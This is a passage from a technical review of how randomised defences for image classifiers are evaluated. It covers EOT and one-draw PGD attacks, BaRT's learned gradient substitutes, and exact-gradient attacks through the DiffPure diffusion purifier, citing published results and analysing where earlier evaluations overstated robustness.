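The result for pruning is the weakest. Gao and colleagues probably attacked the flawed version of the defence, because they used the 2018 code and settings, and the correct version resists even ten draws per step. Their attack also used the Adam optimiser, which follows a running average of recent gradients, so setting the number of draws to one removed the averaging within each step but not between steps.

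The attack broke the resizing defence with fewer steps of the same size, so small steps cannot explain that result. If the step of 0.1 is on the same scale as the budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, then each step is wider than the whole permitted range, and every pixel value lands on one limit or the other regardless of its earlier position. The attack must have worked because a change that fools the network under one layout usually fools it under the others too.

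For k-winners-take-all, the table understates how much computation the published attack used. According to the *Appendix*, the number of noisy copies rose from 100 to 1,000 and then to 20,000 during the attack, and the table lists only the middle value. In its 100 steps, the attack computed about 1.2 million gradients, compared with 40,000 for the one-draw attack.

Gao and colleagues also compared the two attacks using the same number of gradients for each. The defence rotated each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction, and the perturbation budget was 8/255. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, ten steps of five draws and 50 steps of one draw both succeeded every time when any wrong label counted. When the attacker had to produce a chosen label, both succeeded 99.0% of the time. These scores are too close to the maximum to show which attack is stronger, but they show that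 a single draw per step can be enough.

### How small steps average over draws

Gao and colleagues describe the one-draw attack as containing an "implicit expectation across iterations". Ignore the sign function for a moment, and let $g(x,r)$ be the gradient at image $x$ with random numbers $r$. After $K$ steps of size $\alpha$, each with a new draw, the image has moved by

$$x^{K}-x^{0}=\alpha\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}g(x^{k},r_k)\;\approx\;\alpha K\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}g(x^{0},r_k)$$

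The right-hand side is a single step of size $\alpha K$ along the average gradient over $K$ draws, which is the step EOT would take. The approximation holds if the steps are small enough that the gradient for any given draw hardly changes as the image moves over the $K$ steps.

PGD uses the sign function, so it adds up signs instead of gradients. Suppose a pixel value can change by at most 8/255 and its gradient has the right sign on 60% of draws. In a long attack with steps of 2/255, the value ends up on average 4.5/255 from its original position in the right direction. With steps of 0.25/255, it gets to 7.5/255, because the random moves back and forth are much shorter than the distance to the limit. The smaller steps make the attack slower. The value moves on average only a fifth of the step size per step, so it needs about 160 steps to reach the limit, compared with 20 at the larger step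 size.

Implicit averaging fails when the signal is weak and the attack is too short or its steps are too large. If the sign is right on only 51% of draws, steps of 0.25/255 bring the perturbation to only 3.2/255 on average, and moving from the original to the limit at the average net rate would take about 1,600 steps. The attacker then needs smaller steps and many more of them. Smaller steps do not help when a few large gradients outweigh many small ones of the opposite sign, because one-draw PGD then drifts the wrong way at any step size.

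Gao and colleagues' measurements fit this account. On k-winners-take-all, attacks made almost the same progress per gradient whether they used one draw with a small step or many draws with a larger step. On randomised smoothing, one-draw attacks also did best with small steps and EOT attacks with larger ones. A possible explanation, given in the *Appendix*, is that averaging makes the gradient reliable enough for a larger step.

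The amount of noise also mattered. With a standard deviation of 0.25, on pixel values from 0 to 1, one-draw attacks on ImageNet did well if they ran long enough. With a standard deviation of 0.5, they did worse than attacks that averaged over several draws. Attacks aiming for a chosen label succeeded on 40.3% of images with 100 steps of ten draws, but on 34.8% with 1,000 steps of one draw. Each figure is for the best of several step sizes, of which the smallest was 0.5/255. A longer one-draw attack with smaller steps might have narrowed the gap, but it would have needed more computation.

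Two attacks that compute the same number of gradients can take different amounts of time. A graphics card with enough memory can compute the gradients for ten random draws at once, but the steps of an attack must run one after another. On such a card, 100 steps of ten draws each finish much sooner than 1,000 steps of one draw each.

The amount of computation also affects how to read the comparison by Popovic and colleagues, in which averaging over 25 draws per step eliminated the apparent gain from noisy weights. The averaged attack used 25 times as many gradients per step, so the result doesn't show whether a one-draw attack with the same total number of gradients would have done equally well.

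### Robustness and invariance

Most early defences may have had too little randomness, but Gao and colleagues argue that adding more creates another problem. Strong random changes make a network err on ordinary images, so defenders usually retrain it on transformed ones. This makes the network *invariant*, meaning that it gives an image the same label with or without the transformation. If the network is perfectly invariant, attacking it with the defence is the same as attacking it without it.

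They work this out in a model where each "image" is a single number $x$. The two classes, $y=-1$ and $y=+1$, are equally common, and $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean $y$ and variance 1. The undefended classifier returns the sign of $x$, and the attacker may move $x$ by up to ε. The defence adds noise with mean 1 and variance $\sigma^2$. This shifts the class means to 0 and 2, while the classifier's threshold stays at 0. Retraining moves the threshold to 1, halfway between the shifted means.

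Gao and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and let $\Phi_\sigma(z)=\Phi(z/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2})$. The robust accuracies of the undefended classifier, the classifier with noise and the retrained classifier are then:

$$\frac{\Phi(1-\varepsilon)}{\Phi(1)},\qquad \frac{\Phi_\sigma(-\varepsilon)+\Phi_\sigma(2-\varepsilon)}{\Phi_\sigma(0)+\Phi_\sigma(2)},\qquad \frac{\Phi_\sigma(1-\varepsilon)}{\Phi_\sigma(1)}$$

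The table gives the values of these formulas at $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\sigma=1$, along with the ordinary accuracy and the share of all inputs classified correctly under attack.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Correct under attack, of all inputs | Robust accuracy as defined above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, no retraining | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
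| Retrained, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

In the last column, noise raises robustness, retraining reverses part of the gain, and the majority vote eliminates the rest. Gao and colleagues call this a trade-off between robustness and invariance, but the gain arises because their calculation excludes inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. Noise causes errors on many inputs near the threshold, which are also the easiest to attack, so these inputs are no longer counted. Measured over all inputs, the undefended classifier is more accurate under attack than either noisy one, and accuracy under attack rises with invariance.

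The theorem they prove has the same feature. It assumes $\varepsilon=\sigma=1$ and says that robust accuracy falls steadily as the threshold $k$ moves from 0 to 1. The share of all inputs that are correct under attack is

$$\tfrac12\left[\Phi_\sigma(k-1)+\Phi_\sigma(1-k)\right]=\tfrac12$$

for every $k$. Robust accuracy falls only because the classifier gets more inputs right before the attack, which makes the denominator larger. This weakens the case for a trade-off, but it strengthens the more practical conclusion of Gao and colleagues that the apparent robustness is a product of errors.

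The model also leaves out the difficulty of finding an attack. It has only one dimension, so the attacker should move $x$ towards the other class whatever the noise is, and a single draw always gives the right direction. The model therefore can't show when averaging helps.

Experiments on real images point the same way but have a similar weakness. On CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues attacked networks with added Gaussian noise before and after retraining, each time aiming for one fixed label. At a noise level of 0.5, retraining raised the attack's success rate from 0.0% to 18.1% and ordinary accuracy from 12.3% to 71.1%. Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so the network that resisted every attack was barely responding to the image. At a noise level of 0.12, attack success rose less, from 52.1% to 63.1%, while accuracy rose from 23.4% to 83.6%.

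### A detector on which EOT was the weaker attack

In a recent case, an attack with EOT did worse than plain PGD. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) presents ROSS, a detector for images unlike those in the training data. An existing method gives each image a base score that is higher for familiar-looking images. ROSS computes this score for 25 noisy copies of the image and takes the median. If the median is high enough, ROSS adds a bonus that grows as the copies' scores get closer together.

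For their main tests, Stoica and colleagues ran PGD on the base score without noise and checked whether the resulting images also fooled ROSS. They also tried EOT on the whole detector, using CIFAR-10, a budget of 4/255 and five noisy copies. ROSS did better against this attack than against PGD. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random familiar image above a random unfamiliar one, was about 3 points higher. The share of unfamiliar images it let through, at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones, was about 7 points lower.

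Stoica and colleagues attribute this to the base score's gradient being precise while the EOT estimate has high variance. That is plausible, but the two attacks differed in their objective as well as in their use of averaging. The gradient of a median comes only from the middle copy (or the middle two), and the bonus divides by the spread of the scores, which can be close to zero. The full detector may simply be hard to maximise by following its gradient. To isolate the effect of averaging, they would have had to attack the same objective with different numbers of draws.

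They also cite Gao and colleagues for the claim that EOT has no advantage until the noise reaches a standard deviation of 0.5, while ROSS uses 0.1. Gao and colleagues did find a clear advantage at 0.5, but that experiment tested only two noise levels on particular ImageNet networks, so 0.5 is not a general threshold.

### What "EOT is required" can mean

One draw per step was enough to break random cropping, resizing and rotation, so breaking a randomised defence does not always require several. Gao and colleagues say their reruns do not invalidate EOT as a way to build stronger attacks, and their results on randomised smoothing show that EOT can find more adversarial examples for the same number of gradients.

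The claim is easier to defend if it is about the attack's efficiency. Averaging within each step can reduce the number of gradients the attack needs, or save time when a graphics card can process several draws together. But Athalye and colleagues point out that a defence does not become more robust because finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

EOT can also refer to the objective of raising the average loss over all the defence's random choices. In this sense, an attack that makes one new random draw at every step uses EOT with $m=1$, because each gradient is an unbiased estimate of the average gradient. The original tests fell short of such an attack. Xie and colleagues reused a small fixed set of layouts when testing the resizing defence, and Dhillon and colleagues stopped after one step when testing the pruning defence.

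A successful one-draw attack is enough to show that a defence is broken. If it fails, the next things to try are smaller steps, more steps and more draws. Even these may not be enough, because in the corrected result on activation pruning, the attack that finally broke the defence used a different gradient.

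## Barrage of Random Transforms: approximate against exact gradients

The early randomised defences each relied on one kind of random change. In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) asked whether many weak changes could combine into a strong defence. Their method, BaRT, picks several image transformations at random, applies them in random order, each with a random strength, and passes the result to a classifier.

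BaRT has 25 transformations, including JPEG compression, swirling, zooming, added noise and changes of colour. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes them as ten groups. Choosing $k$ items out of $n$ in a random order gives $n!/(n-k)!$ possible sequences, as Mucsányi and colleagues point out. Choosing five of the ten groups gives 30,240 sequences, and using all ten gives 3,628,800, before counting the random strengths. A large number of possible sequences does not by itself make an EOT average less accurate, because the error depends on how much the gradients vary between draws.

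NVIDIA's developer article about the same work, *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, gives the main ImageNet results. "Top-1" means the network's highest-ranked label is correct, and "top-5" means the correct label is among its five highest-ranked.

| Network | Top-1, no attack | Top-1, attacked | Top-5, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 78% | 0.7% | 4.4% |
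| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 78% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 76% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, 5 transformations | 65% | 16% | 51% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, 10 transformations | 65% | 36% | 57% |

The paper's best-known claim, a 24-fold gain over earlier work, comes from dividing 36% by 1.5%. The ratio is so large partly because the adversarially trained network did hardly better than the undefended one. That network had been trained against single-step attacks, which gives little protection against PGD. The gain is about tenfold in top-5 accuracy.

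The attack looked thorough for its time. It used PGD with up to 40 draws per step, and all the experiments together took almost a year of computing time on NVIDIA's DGX servers. NVIDIA counts this amount of computation in the defence's favour, by analogy with cryptography, where a code is secure enough if breaking it would take too much computation to attempt. That argument works only if no other attack needs less computation.

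### Small networks in place of the gradient

Some of BaRT's transformations have no usable derivative, so the attack relied on BPDA. Instead of using the identity as the substitute, Raff and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation. If $t(x;\theta)$ is the transformed image for random settings $\theta$, the substitute $\tilde t_\phi$ has weights $\phi$ that solve

$$\min_\phi \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_\theta\left\|\tilde t_\phi(x_i;\theta)-t(x_i;\theta)\right\|_2$$

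over $N$ training images. The substitute receives the image's three colour channels, two channels with the coordinates of each pixel, and one further channel for each random setting. It therefore has the exact settings of the transformation it must imitate, such as the angle of a swirl. During the attack, the gradient travels back from the classifier through one substitute after another until it reaches the original image.

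NVIDIA justifies this by saying that if two functions are approximately equal, their gradients should be too, but they need not be. The functions $x$ and $x+0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differ by more than 0.01, but the first has a slope of 1 everywhere, while the slope of the second varies between −9 and 11. The formula above trains a substitute to produce the right picture, but doesn't directly train it to have the right slopes.

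### The same defence under different gradients

Sitawarin and colleagues tested the substitutes in 2022 by comparing them with exact gradients. Raff and colleagues helped with details but could not release the code or the weights, so Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT without a few of its transformations. One was patented, one had an incomplete published implementation and one was too slow.

They also lacked the computing power for a full study on ImageNet, so they used Imagenette, a ten-class subset. Their results are evidence about BaRT's design, not a new measurement of the model that scored 36%, and accuracies on ten classes can't be compared directly with accuracies on a thousand.

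Each draw applied ten transformations. Every attack used PGD with EOT, with 40 steps of size 4/255 and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The attacks differed only in how they computed the gradient. The table gives the accuracy under each attack.

| Version of BaRT | No attack | Learned substitutes | Identity | Exact gradients where available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiable transformations only (21) | 87.43% | 65.28% | 41.25% | 26.06% |
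| Full set (26) | 88.10% | 52.32% | 36.49% | 25.24% |

On the differentiable version, learned substitutes overstated robust accuracy by at least 39 points. They also did worse than the identity, which needs no training and does not model the transformations. The gradient that Raff and colleagues had put considerable effort into was therefore probably worse than the simplest one available.

For the full set, the attack in the last column uses exact gradients for the differentiable transformations and learned substitutes for the other five. A draw of ten transformations contains about two of those five on average. The attack remained effective with that many, and the full version had slightly lower accuracy under attack than the version with only differentiable transformations. In this experiment, the transformations without derivatives added no measurable robustness.

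"Exact" needs a qualification. JPEG compression and the reduction of colour precision both round numbers, and a rounding function is flat almost everywhere. Sitawarin and colleagues replaced rounding to the nearest whole number, written $\lfloor x\rceil$, with

$$\lfloor x\rceil+(x-\lfloor x\rceil)^3$$

This has slope $3(x-\lfloor x\rceil)^2$, which rises from 0 at a whole number to 0.75 halfway to the next. They used the smooth version in the forward pass as well, which slightly altered the defence, and the gradients are exact for this altered defence.

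### Why the substitutes failed

Sitawarin and colleagues suggest four reasons. The easiest to check is the reach of the substitute networks. Each network has six layers, and each computes a pixel from a small square of its neighbours. The first five layers use 5 by 5 squares, which extend two pixels in every direction, and the last uses 3 by 3 squares, which extend one. An output pixel can therefore depend only on input pixels up to $5\times2+1=11$ places away.

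If a crop removes the 50 leftmost columns of a 224-pixel-wide Imagenette image and enlarges the rest to fill the frame, the new left edge shows the colours that were 50 pixels to its right. The substitute receives each pixel's coordinates, but its output at a pixel cannot depend on colours that far away. No amount of training lets it imitate such a crop, and it sends the gradient back to the wrong part of the image.

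Limited reach helps explain why the substitutes lost to exact gradients, but not why they lost to the identity, which has no reach at all. The other three reasons matter more here:

- Training may have settled on a poor imitation. All the substitutes had a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel. On a scale from 0 to 1 this allows a typical error of up to 0.1, or about 25 steps out of 255, while the attacker can move a value by only 16 steps. A substitute could meet that standard and still misjudge how the output responds to changes as small as the attacker's.
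- The substitutes trained on untouched photographs. In the attack, most of them received images that other transformations had already altered.
- Errors compound along the chain. The gradient passes through every substitute in turn, so a single bad one can spoil it. If each of ten substitutes preserved 90% of the useful signal, only 35% would be left at the end.

The identity may have done better because it adds no random error at each stage. The result for the full set also fits the last explanation, since about two learned substitutes per draw did little harm, while a long chain of them did a lot.

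Sitawarin and colleagues recommend that future defences of this kind use only differentiable transformations, so that evaluators can attack them properly. *MOAT* (2026), a defence against images designed to slow down a vision network, does not follow this advice. It combines random resizing with rounding and presents both as obstacles to an adaptive attacker. Rounding obstructs a naive gradient attack, but the BaRT results suggest that it may mainly make the defence harder to test.

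### When exact gradients were not enough

BaRT might have done badly because its settings were poorly chosen. To rule this out, Sitawarin and colleagues searched for the strongest settings with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose what to try next. One search took about two days on two graphics cards. The final Imagenette defence had 18 types of transformation, all differentiable, and applied 14 in each draw. It classified an image by averaging the probabilities over 20 draws.

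They then attacked both this defence and a version tuned for CIFAR-10 in the same three ways. Every attack could differentiate through the transformations.

| Attack | Imagenette, ε = 16/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.04% | 81.12% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.46% | 61.13% |
| PGD with EOT (baseline) | 70.79% | 33.83% |
| New attack | 6.34% | 29.91% |

The baseline attack made the defence look strong on Imagenette. The new attack lowered the defence's accuracy by another 64 points, and none of that drop came from replacing approximate transformation gradients with exact ones.

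AutoAttack, the standard suite, did worst. It runs four attacks and usually stops working on an image once the classifier gets it wrong. That makes sense for a deterministic classifier, but a random one may have made the error by chance and may classify the same image correctly on the next draw. Even when Sitawarin and colleagues counted every image that the classifier got wrong at any point during the attack, accuracy was 77.34%.

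The suite's special mode for randomised models, which averages over 20 draws, was weaker still. It left accuracy at 88.62%, less than half a point below accuracy without an attack. Agreement between this mode and an ordinary PGD test, such as the one *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports at about 76%, is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

### The loss

The new attack maximises the linear loss on averaged logits, one of the two strongest objectives in the comparison by Sitawarin and colleagues described earlier. The table gives the accuracy of the tuned Imagenette defence under 200-step attacks.

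| Objective | 5 draws per step | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss (baseline) | 74.81% | 74.46% | 76.06% |
| Cross-entropy on averaged probabilities | 73.82% | 70.71% | 68.51% |
| Linear loss on averaged logits | 70.67% | 66.59% | 62.48% |
| Linear loss with the skip gradient method | 66.93% | 62.57% | 59.61% |

Using four times as many draws made the linear-loss attack 8 points stronger but did not improve the baseline attack. An evaluator who raised the number of draws to check whether the baseline had converged would have found that accuracy stayed at about 75%, although a better attack reduced it to 6%.

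The last row adds a technique from *transfer attacks*, in which an attacker builds adversarial examples on one network and uses them against another. A randomised defence resembles a huge collection of networks, one for each draw. The attacker can compute gradients for only a few of them, but the altered image must also work against the rest.

The skip gradient method changes how the gradient passes back through a residual network, whose blocks each add a correction $F(z)$ to their input $z$. A block's true derivative is $I+F'(z)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The method replaces this with $I+\gamma F'(z)$, where $\gamma=0.5$, to give more weight to the direct path around the block. The usual explanation is that this path preserves low-level image information, which transfers better. In attacks of 800 steps with ten draws each, the method lowered accuracy from 58.26% to 51.68%. The strongest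 attack on this defence therefore used exact gradients for the transformations and deliberately inexact ones for the classifier.

### Momentum

The baseline attack forgets each gradient as soon as it has taken a step. An attack with momentum keeps a running total, or velocity $v$, which it updates with the sign $s_t$ of each new gradient estimate:

$$v_t=\mu v_{t-1}+s_t=s_t+\mu s_{t-1}+\mu^2 s_{t-2}+\dots$$

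The damping constant $\mu$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly old gradients fade. Suppose the signs for a pixel value have mean $\bar s$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and are independent from step to step. After many steps, the velocity has mean $\bar s/(1-\mu)$ and variance $\sigma^2/(1-\mu^2)$, so its squared noise relative to its signal is

$$\frac{\sigma^2/(1-\mu^2)}{\bar s^2/(1-\mu)^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{\bar s^2}\cdot\frac{1-\mu}{1+\mu}$$

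With $\mu=0.9$, the factor on the right is 1/19, the same reduction as averaging 19 independent signs. With $\mu=0.99$, it is 1/199. This reduction helps only if the useful direction hardly changes over that many steps, so a value of $\mu$ that suits one defence can be too high for another.

Sitawarin and colleagues found the attack very sensitive to this choice. They avoided the problem by using AggMo, an optimiser that keeps several velocities with different damping constants and moves along their average. They used six velocities, but four or more gave about the same result.

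Momentum seems to have mattered more than the loss. With AggMo but without the new loss, accuracy fell to 23%, though much more slowly. With the new loss and the skip gradient method but no momentum, it fell only to 51%. The full attack reduced accuracy to 6.34% and took more than a thousand steps to begin levelling off. In their conference slides, Sitawarin and colleagues advise evaluators to use at least a few thousand steps.

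BaRT's creators had checked whether their own attack used too few steps. With five transformations, going from 40 steps to 520 lowered top-1 accuracy only from 19.4% to 18.3%. With ten transformations, the gradients at successive steps were almost at right angles, and they took this as evidence that no single change to an image could survive so many different transformations.

The later results point to another explanation, that successive gradients can be nearly at right angles because each estimate is mostly noise or because the substitutes are wrong. Either problem can make extra steps almost useless. On the tuned Imagenette defence, most images had changes that survived the random transformations. *DRIFT* likewise attributes BaRT's weakness to gradients that still share a direction across transformations, which an attacker can find by averaging.

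### Does lower variance explain the stronger attacks?

Sitawarin and colleagues attribute their results to the variance of the gradient across draws, which was lower in the stronger attacks. They computed the variance of the gradients' signs and averaged it over all pixel values. Since a sign is either +1 or −1, its variance is 1 minus the square of its mean. The baseline's variance was 0.97, so for a typical pixel value only about 59% of draws gave the same sign.

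The baseline used a different random sequence of transformations for every draw. Sitawarin and colleagues also found that the attack improved when all draws within a step shared one sequence and differed only in their other random settings. This change lowered the variance to 0.94, which corresponds to about 62% agreement. It alone cut accuracy under the EOT attack from 70.79% to 51.44%.

All the attacks except the baseline used a shared sequence, so part of the gap between 70.79% and 6.34% comes from sharing the sequence, and the effect of the loss is hard to isolate. The new loss and the skip gradient method without momentum reached 51%, about the same as the old loss with a shared sequence. The comparison of objectives has the same problem, because the baseline row differs from the others in both its sequences and its loss.

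Variance is also a doubtful explanation for why sharing helped. Let $A$ be the variance between the average gradients of different sequences, and $B$ the average variance within one sequence. If the attack picks a new sequence at each step, the squared error of an average over $m$ draws is

$$\frac{A+B}{m}\ \text{ with separate sequences,}\qquad A+\frac{B}{m}\ \text{ with a shared one.}$$

Sharing a sequence can only increase this error. The measured variance fell because it is the spread of the draws around their own step's average, and draws from the same sequence are more alike. With $A=0.03$ and $B=0.94$, taken from the published figures, the squared error after ten draws is about 0.10 with separate sequences and 0.12 with a shared one. Perhaps sharing helps the attack because each step makes clear progress against one sequence and later steps average over the others.

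### CIFAR-10 and the MIME attack

On CIFAR-10, the new attack lowered accuracy by only about 4 points more than the baseline, which had already reduced it to 33.83%. An evaluator who uses plain EOT therefore loses much more attack strength on some defences than on others, even when the defences share a design.

Contrary to the original claim, adversarial training outperformed the random transformations on both datasets. A deterministic network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues kept 37.10% accuracy on Imagenette and 45.30% on CIFAR-10, against 6.34% and 29.91% for the random transformations. When Sitawarin and colleagues combined the two methods, the defence's accuracy rose to 41.30% on CIFAR-10 but only to 8.68% on Imagenette. They trained with 50-step attacks, which were probably too weak for the network to learn much from.

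One objection is that the tuned defence contained no transformations without derivatives, unlike the original BaRT. Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, raise this point and offer an attack that works on the full set. They call it MIME, and it combines EOT with a single momentum term:

$$g^{(i)}=\gamma g^{(i-1)}+\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial t(x^{(i)})}\right]$$

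Here $\gamma$ is the damping constant, set to 0.5. The derivative is taken with respect to the transformed image $t(x)$ instead of $x$. As written, this amounts to using the identity as the substitute for every transformation.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), MIME reduced accuracy from 98.40% to 3.40% when BaRT applied one transformation, from 95.30% to 15.00% with five, and from 92.50% to 43.50% with ten. More transformations made the attack harder, but it is less certain that they made the defence more robust, because MIME used only ten steps, with ten draws per step. Each step was 0.0031, a tenth of the budget, so if the step size is fixed, a pixel value reaches the limit only if all ten steps move it in the same direction. A damping constant of 0.5 reduces the noise only as much as tripling the number of draws would.

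On Imagenette, attacks using exact gradients outperformed those using the identity approximation by 15 points, and the strongest attack required over a thousand steps. The true robust accuracy of BaRT with ten transformations is therefore probably well below 43.50%.

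## DiffPure: computing gradients through a diffusion model

Some of BaRT's transformations have no usable derivative, so attackers had to approximate one. DiffPure is differentiable throughout, so every random draw has an exact gradient, but it is difficult to compute within a graphics card's memory. Between 2022 and 2026, stronger attacks lowered DiffPure's measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.64% to 42.75%, and much of that drop came from better gradients.

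### How DiffPure cleans an image

DiffPure first mixes the incoming image $x_a$ with Gaussian noise $z$:

$$x_T=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_T}\,z$$

In the main CIFAR-10 tests, $T$ is 100 and $\bar\alpha_T$ is about 0.90, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. The diffusion model works with pixel values from −1 to 1, where the attacker's budget of 8/255 becomes about 0.06. The standard deviation of the noise is therefore about five times the largest change the attacker can make to a pixel value.

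The model then removes the noise in 100 steps. A common form of the step is

$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right)+\sigma_t z_t$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is a neural network that estimates the noise in $x_t$, $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are fixed numbers that set the amount of noise at each stage, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of the first $t$ values of $\alpha$. Each step also adds a little new noise $z_t$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so each run of this defence draws about 310,000 random numbers.

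Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones, but this doesn't guarantee that any particular image comes out clean. They also prove an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the original. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *ADBM* that this bound is larger than the attacker's perturbation, so it can't show that purification removes any of the perturbation. The evidence that DiffPure works therefore comes from tests.

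In the original tests, DiffPure appeared to be more robust than adversarial training. With a WideResNet-28-10 classifier (28 layers, ten times the standard width), it kept 70.64% accuracy at a budget of 8/255. The best adversarially trained network of the same design, without extra training data, kept 65.24%.

### Why ordinary backpropagation runs out of memory

Backpropagation uses the values that each layer produced in the forward pass, so software keeps them all in memory. DiffPure runs a network of about 100 million parameters for 100 steps in a row, and the software has to keep every layer's values from every step. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) measured the memory use of an ordinary implementation on a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images, and found that it grew in proportion to the number of steps and had exceeded the capacity of an RTX A6000 graphics card by 30 steps.

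Attackers have dealt with this in several ways, most of which give up some accuracy in the gradient.

### BPDA: skipping the purifier

The least computationally demanding option is BPDA with the identity as the substitute, so the gradient skips the purifier. This needs almost no memory, but it is a very weak attack against DiffPure. In tests by Nie and colleagues, accuracy under BPDA with averaged draws was 81.40%. In a 2026 study, *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, it was 86.08%, compared with 93.72% without an attack.

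An example that Nie and colleagues use for another purpose helps explain this failure. Suppose the "image" is a single number that follows a normal distribution with variance $\sigma_0^2$, and the diffusion model has learned this distribution perfectly. The derivative of the whole purifier, including the stage that adds the noise, is then

$$\frac{\partial \hat x}{\partial x_a}=\frac{\bar\alpha_T\,\sigma_0^2}{1-\bar\alpha_T+\bar\alpha_T\,\sigma_0^2}$$

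With $\bar\alpha_T=0.90$, this derivative is about 0.90 when $\sigma_0^2=1$ and about 0.08 when $\sigma_0^2=0.01$. The purifier keeps the kinds of change that are common in the training data and removes most of the rest. In real images, the first case corresponds roughly to broad patterns of light and colour, and the second to fine speckle. BPDA treats both derivatives as 1, so the attacker uses much of the perturbation budget on speckle that the purifier then removes.

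### The adjoint method: solving the equation backwards

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method to test the defence more strongly than BPDA could. The method treats denoising as a stochastic differential equation, in which the image changes continuously under a deterministic drift and random noise. The attacker stores only the purified image and the gradient at that image, so memory use does not grow with the number of steps. A solver then runs the equation in the opposite direction, recovering the earlier states one by one and updating the gradient along the way.

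The gradient is exact if the solver takes infinitely small steps. With a finite step $h$, the recovered states differ from the ones the image actually passed through. Leaving out the noise, one step of the purifier is $x'=x+hf(x)$, where $f$ is the pull. The step back starts at $x'$ and has to use $f(x')$ instead of $f(x)$, so it arrives at

$$\tilde x=x'-hf(x')\approx x-h^2f'(x)f(x)$$

The error in one step is of order $h^2$. A full run takes a number of steps proportional to $1/h$, so the error builds up to order $h$. The solver then computes derivatives at slightly wrong images.

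Nie and colleagues checked for this. In the one-dimensional example above, the gradient error shrank steadily as they reduced the step size. However, the pull in that example is linear in $x$, so its derivative is the same at every $x$. An error in the recovered state therefore cannot affect the gradient, and the example could not have exposed the problem. They also reduced the step from 0.001 to 0.0001 on real images, and robust accuracy barely changed. Raising the number of draws past five did not lower it either. The attack appeared to have converged, but later attacks found robust accuracy to be more than 20 points lower.

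Reducing the step size tenfold should have removed most of the solver's error, so that error may not be the main reason the attack was weak. Bugs in the code that computes the gradient could also have weakened it.

A different defence provides cleaner evidence against the adjoint method. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, tested SODEF, which does not use diffusion and is small enough for ordinary backpropagation. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 57.76% with adjoint gradients and 49.28% with exact ones. The classifier alone kept 53.69%, so SODEF seemed to help when the attack used adjoint gradients and to do harm when it used exact ones.

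### The surrogate process: a shorter purifier

Lee and Kim could not run ordinary backpropagation through DiffPure's 100 steps, so they differentiated a shorter version that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker computes exact gradients through this shorter purifier, uses them to create an adversarial image, and then uses that image against the full purifier.

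The surrogate's gradient is inexact because it belongs to a slightly different defence. Both versions use the same network and remove the same amount of noise, so the surrogate should respond to most input changes much as the full defence does, unlike the identity. Lee and Kim add that using fewer steps makes the gradient less random. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with the surrogate.

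### Checkpointing: storing the states and recomputing the rest

Gradient checkpointing gives the exact gradient without keeping every layer's values. Let $D_t(x_t,z_t)$ be the denoising step that turns $x_t$ into $x_{t-1}$. On the way forwards, the attacker stores only the image $x_t$ and the noise $z_t$ at each step and discards everything else. On the way back, the attacker starts with the gradient of the loss at the purified image, $g_0=\nabla_{x_0}L$, and repeats the following for $t=1,\dots,T$:

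1. Load $x_t$ and $z_t$ from storage.
2. Run step $D_t$ again, this time keeping its layers' values.
3. Compute the gradient at the step's input, and release the memory:

$$g_t=\left(\frac{\partial D_t(x_t,z_t)}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top}g_{t-1}$$

After the last repetition, multiplying $g_T$ by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$ takes the gradient back through the noise-adding stage to the attacker's image. This procedure is the ordinary chain rule, so the gradient is exact. The stored noise is essential because rerunning a step with new noise would give the derivative of a different path.

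Memory holds the layers of one step at a time instead of all 100. The papers call this constant memory, which is nearly true. The stored states grow with the number of steps, but for a CIFAR-10 image the states and noise of a whole run take only about 2.5 megabytes at standard precision. The MEFA study moves them to the computer's main memory and reports that its gradients match those of ordinary backpropagation to within about one part in a million.

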